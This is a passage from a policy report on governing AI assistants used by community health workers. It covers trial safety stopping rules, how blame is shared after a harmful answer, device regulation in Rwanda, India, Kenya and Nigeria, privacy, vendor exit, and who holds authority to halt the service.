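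Deaths and missed urgent referrals need a separate rule, because an assistant could prevent many return visits for minor complaints while causing a few deaths, and the overall results would still look good. Suppose nine patients die in the assisted group and two in an equally large comparison group. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, so the difference wouldn't be significant by the usual test. The programme should still pause and investigate, since waiting for stronger evidence would put more patients at risk. In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend suspending the trial.

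A programme with 200 CHWs can't run the fourth study alone. It can do the first three, then run the fourth with other programmes that use the same type of assistant, as long as they all define treatment failure the same way and follow up patients on the same days. Until those results arrive, it should describe its assistant as unproven and limit it to the tasks where a mistake is least likely to cause a death.

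## Deciding who is responsible and who can stop the system

Several organisations shape an assistant's answer before it reaches a patient. If the answer does harm, each of them can blame another unless they have agreed in advance who is responsible for what. They also need to agree on who can switch the assistant off, because the first person to notice a danger may not control the software.

### One harmful answer and the six parties behind it

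Suppose the two-year-old boy with fever is unusually sleepy. The CHW skips the danger-sign checklist and describes him to the assistant, including his sleepiness. The assistant replies that rest will help and that she should visit again in the morning. The boy dies overnight. Investigators find that the model company released a new version ten days earlier, and that the software builder switched to it without rerunning the local test.

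| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHW | The boy was unusually sleepy, which her training lists as a danger sign | Whether she used the checklist and what she told his mother | Skipping the checklist, but not the quality of the advice |
| Supervisor | Nothing until after the death | Coaching, as far as her time allowed | Problems she saw or heard about and ignored |
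| Programme | Some CHWs skip the checklist | The assistant's tasks, the training and the phone line | Letting CHWs ask about a sick child without completing the checklist |
| Ministry | What the programme had promised | The guidelines, the CHW's scope of practice and permission to launch | Errors in its guidelines, and approving a service that nobody could halt |
| Software builder | The model had changed and nobody had tested it | The instructions, the model version and the release | Releasing an untested version |
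| Model company | How the new version did in its own tests, but perhaps not that CHWs relied on it | The model's behaviour and its release dates | Faults it knew about and any notice it had promised |

These are judgements about fairness, and a court might decide differently. The CHW made a real mistake, but the builder's mistake could affect every child whose CHW asked a similar question. The CHW is still the easiest to blame, because the family knows her and her name is on the visit record.

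Errors can also come from official documents. In the ASHABot pilot, Ramjee and colleagues traced three of the nine inaccurate answers to discrepancies in government-approved material, such as inconsistent doses. An ASHA who checked one of those answers against her handbook might have found the same mistake there.

### Why "the worker decides" can shift blame

A common safeguard is a rule that the assistant only advises and the health worker makes the final decision. This moves responsibility to the person least able to judge the advice. Even the CHEWs in Kano, who have three-year diplomas, followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones, and ASHAs start with only three or four weeks of training.

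ASHAs also had reasons to trust ASHABot. They first tried it on questions they could already answer, then checked its answers less often as they gained confidence. They said they were more inclined to believe the bot than their ANM if the two disagreed. Its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA told the researchers that "whatever the government says is correct". A ministry that agrees to be named as an assistant's partner can't fairly blame workers for trusting it.

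There is still a good case for leaving the decision with the worker. She is the only person who can see the patient, and she may notice something that never reached the software. ASHAs sometimes challenge authority. One told Ramjee and colleagues that her ANM had given a deworming drug to a woman who was three months pregnant, when ASHAs expect to give it in the sixth month. The ANM dismissed her concern, so she reported it to a doctor. Requiring workers to obey the assistant would remove this kind of check.

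An ASHA's judgement can be wrong too. Only one of the 20 ASHAs reported disagreeing with the bot. She disagreed twice, over when to take iron tablets and whether an ASHA's job includes helping victims of violence. The researchers thought the bot was right both times.

The programme can leave the decision with the CHW without making her liable for the assistant's mistakes. She should face no penalty for following wrong advice if she completed the checklist and stayed within her permitted tasks. She should also be free to refuse the advice or refer the patient. She would still be accountable for skipping the checklist, knowingly going beyond her scope or hiding an incident. The programme and the ministry should agree on who compensates the family.

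A worker who expects blame has a strong reason to hide a mistake, and the programme needs her account of it to protect the next patient. Protecting her from blame might give her less reason to question the AI's advice, but tying that protection to the checklist leaves her with a duty she can realistically carry out.

### ANMs' fear of answering on the record

Supervisors also worried about accountability, which helps explain why so few of ASHABot's forwarded questions received a consensus answer. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one ANM said. Most ANMs ignored a question they couldn't answer rather than reply "I don't know". That reply would have let the software forward the question to someone else at once.

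A minority of ANMs felt less exposed because ASHABot pooled several replies into one anonymous answer. Pooling may encourage them to reply, but if three ANMs agree on the wrong dose, it is unclear who is responsible. The logs may not show who replied either, because two ANMs who were neighbours sometimes answered questions on each other's phones.

A paid clinician should therefore take responsibility for any answer that affects treatment. ANMs could still contribute what they know, with a written promise that nobody will use an honest mistake or an "I don't know" against them.

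### Which rules apply in late 2026

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* covers the models behind these assistants. It deals with large multimodal models, also known as general-purpose foundation models, which accept and produce several kinds of data. WHO cited ChatGPT and Bard when it launched the guidance, and warned of risks in low- and middle-income countries in particular, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The guidance isn't law, but it describes separate duties for developers, for the organisations that deploy a model and for governments. WHO gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards and urges them to use laws and regulations regardless of a model's risk or benefit.

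National device rules are narrower because they usually depend on what a product's maker intends it to do. So a general chatbot may not count as a medical device even when a health worker uses it to treat a child.

**Rwanda** has the most detailed rules of the four countries. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) took effect in December 2025 and cover standalone software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The regulator aims to process a new application within nine months. Developers must report serious adverse events within ten days, keep a version history and have a procedure for restoring an earlier one. They also need approval before releasing a major change, such as a new machine-learning model for diagnosis.

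The risk category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software guides care. A product that covers several conditions goes into the highest category that applies. An assistant that advises on treating any illness, including severe malaria, would therefore probably fall into one of the top two of four categories, which require quarterly reports on the model's stability. One that only answers reference questions could face lighter rules.

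**India** published its final guidance, CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software*, in July 2026. Under it, off-the-shelf software with no medical purpose and software solely for training or education may fall outside the device rules. Calling an assistant a training tool is not enough to exempt it, because the exemption depends on what each function does, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). Conventus Law notes that even an otherwise exempt information system may come under the rules if it recommends treatment. Makers of AI devices may also have to test a foreign model on representative Indian patients and monitor it for invented answers after launch.

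CDSCO, India's device regulator, defines intended use partly by a product's promotional material. A company that advertises its general chatbot as a way to diagnose illness could therefore bring it under the device rules.

**Kenya's** rules are less settled. The Star (2026) reported that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board published a guideline on medical software in April, but *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it a draft. In May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) also described the rules as unfinished. They cover symptom checkers and software that helps clinicians make decisions. Makers would have to prove that a product is safe before selling it and send the regulator updates every year.

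Kenya's data requirement could be a serious obstacle. A board official told The Star that developers must show they will keep data in Kenya and won't share it with third parties, but most assistants send each question to a model company's servers, often abroad. A programme needs a written answer from the board on whether removing patients' names is enough or whether the programme has to run a model inside the country.

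Kenya has no separate AI law to fill the gaps. A proposed bill would have created a commissioner with powers to register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints. Ngugi (2026) reported in October, in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, that a Senate committee had rejected the bill because heavy fines and compliance costs could drive out small local developers. The committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

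Nigeria's 2023 data protection law treats health information as sensitive. The country's medicines agency, NAFDAC, regulates medical devices, so a programme there should ask NAFDAC in writing whether it considers an AI assistant for community health extension workers (CHEWs) a device.

| | A programme's assistant that advises on treatment | A general chatbot on a worker's own phone |
|---|---|---|
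| WHO guidance (not binding) | Covered | Covered |
| Rwanda | Covered | Probably not, unless its maker claims a medical purpose |
| India | Probably covered | Probably not, unless its maker claims a medical purpose |
| Kenya | Probably covered once the rules are final | Unclear |
| Nigeria | Needs a ruling | Needs a ruling |

These are interpretations of the rules, and regulators may disagree. The model company also may not count as the maker. If a programme adds local guidelines to a general model and offers the result for treating children, the programme has itself given the model a medical purpose.

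### Chatbots on workers' own phones

Many health workers probably already use public chatbots, as the Community Health Impact Coalition survey suggested, although some respondents may have used AI for reports or translation rather than patient care. If a CHW asks a public chatbot about a sick child, no programme has a record of the conversation or can stop the chatbot from giving bad answers.

A ban on public chatbots would be hard to enforce and would discourage workers from admitting they had used one. A programme could instead ask workers about their use without threatening punishment, and set a few firm limits. For example, workers should never enter a patient's name into a public chatbot, rely on one for a dose or let one delay a referral. Incident reviewers should ask about these tools too, since the official assistant's logs may be empty when the advice came from another chatbot.

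### When a funder or vendor leaves

A good health service can shut down for reasons unrelated to its patients. Babyl provided medical consultations by phone in Rwanda and had registered more than two million people. It closed in 2023 after its British parent company, Babylon Health, collapsed.

Public funders can leave just as suddenly. Cuts by the United States and other donors were already reaching community health workers by May 2025, according to *Can AI help lighten the load for community health workers?* (Igoe, 2025). If such cuts eliminate the job of the nurse on the phone line, the assistant may keep running, and these workers would still get advice but with less oversight.

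Model companies can also interrupt a service at short notice. In June 2026, the Kenyan news site Techweez reported disruptions for Claude users after Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model. A programme that had tested only that model would have had to stop or switch to an untested one.

Few governments own these projects. In a survey co-written by Nate Miller of 28 nonprofits that run CHW programmes in 18 countries, 61% of the nonprofits were piloting AI tools. Nonprofits or private organisations led 48% of the AI projects with government approval, and 19% had no government involvement. Governments jointly led 22% and solely owned none. Miller also mapped 38 programmes and found that only one, Afya-Tek in Tanzania, was part of a national system.

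A funder that donates only model credits does little to solve this problem, because the credits cover a small part of the cost. At the Rwandan study's price per answer, a year of answers for 1,000 CHWs would cost about $1,060. The reviews in the monitoring plan would cost about $54,000, not including pay for someone to answer the phone.

### What to put in writing before launch

The programme, ministry, software builder and funder should sign one agreement that covers at least the following:

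| Subject | What to settle |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | What the assistant may answer for each kind of worker, and who can extend the list |
| Harm | Who investigates, who compensates the family and when the CHW has protection |
| Incidents | The CHW phones the clinical lead the same day, and the lead informs the ministry and suppliers within 24 hours and the regulator by the legal deadline |
| Logs | The programme keeps its own copy of recordings, transcripts, answers, instructions and model versions, which investigators can see without the supplier's permission |
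| Consent and privacy | What CHWs tell patients, where the data goes, how long it stays there and who can link it to a name |
| Model changes | The supplier keeps the version fixed, gives at least 90 days' notice and leaves the old version running until the new one passes the local test |
| Halting | Who can stop one topic or the whole service, and who can restart it |
| Afterwards | Which charts and phone numbers CHWs use instead, and who pays for them |

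The 90 days are a suggestion, and Rwanda may require longer because major changes must be approved first. A small programme may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large model company. It could instead choose an open model and keep running it itself, but it would then need staff to maintain the servers and fix security problems.

Privacy needs particular care because the patient is not the person typing. In a small village, a description like "a woman with twins whose husband hits her" may identify someone without naming her. One ASHA wanted to ask ASHABot about domestic violence but feared that a leak would harm the woman's family. Another typed a question about menstruation, then deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced the bot would read it.

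Performance monitoring can make these fears worse. A few ASHAs asked as many questions as they could because they thought somebody was evaluating them. Ramjee and colleagues warn that the government might also want to use the logs to decide workers' incentives. That could deter workers from asking basic questions. Safety reviewers should see a code instead of the worker's name. One named person can hold the key that links codes to names and use it only when a patient may be in danger.

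Community health workers should tell patients in their own language that a computer will process what they say and that refusing won't affect their care. Recording a visit needs separate permission. In an emergency, treatment and referral come first.

### Who can halt the service within a day

The programme's clinical lead, her deputy and a named ministry official should each be able to stop the assistant alone, without asking the funder or waiting for the software builder. Restarting it should take two people, including a clinician who has seen the new test results. Nobody whose job depends on the number of users should be the only person able to stop it. Any community health worker or supervisor should be able to call for a halt, and the clinical lead should have to answer the same day.

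The off switch has to work on the phones CHWs use. A WhatsApp service or hotline can replace its answers with a fixed message within minutes. A model that runs offline, as MAM-AI does, can't be switched off remotely until the phone connects. The app could stop giving advice after seven days without contacting the server, but that would penalise the most remote workers. A compromise is to let treatment advice expire but keep the fixed charts available.

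Stopping the assistant also carries risks, because some CHWs will turn to a public chatbot. The message telling CHWs about the stoppage should explain what went wrong, which recent advice to distrust and what to use instead. The team should practise before launch by switching the assistant off without warning on an ordinary weekday. The next day, it can phone 30 CHWs to ask whether they saw the message and could find their charts.

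### Building the foundations first or deploying now

Living Goods, a nonprofit that supports CHWs, and the aid organisation CARE want governments to lead and fund data systems, standards and oversight before AI for community health expands. In November, *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reported their argument that donors often pay for pilots but not for the maintenance, training and oversight that a lasting service needs. They add that better supervision and reliable medicine supplies will often achieve more than AI. Vital Strategies' *Foundations Futures Reimagining Public Health in the Artificial Intelligence Era* likewise attributes slow adoption to weak data, connectivity and staffing rather than a shortage of algorithms.

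The Tony Blair Institute argues that governments should move faster, counting the harm existing health systems do and introducing suitable tools while they build the infrastructure. It also warns against automatically choosing low-risk tools that achieve little. This is a fair challenge to cautious programmes, since patients with no access to a clinician can die while officials write standards.

But delaying an assistant leads to deaths only if the assistant would save lives, and no published trial has shown that one used by community health workers does. Critics of WHO's pause on rectal artesunate had stronger grounds, because a large randomised trial had found fewer deaths among young children given the drug. The harm in current care is also a reason to adopt better-tested remedies first, such as the fixed-rule digital tools that helped nurses in Burkina Faso check for danger signs.

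A carefully supervised pilot with 200 CHWs needs medicines in the clinics, a nurse who answers the phone and someone with the authority to switch the assistant off. It can start without a national data exchange, and waiting for one could delay the evidence that governments need.
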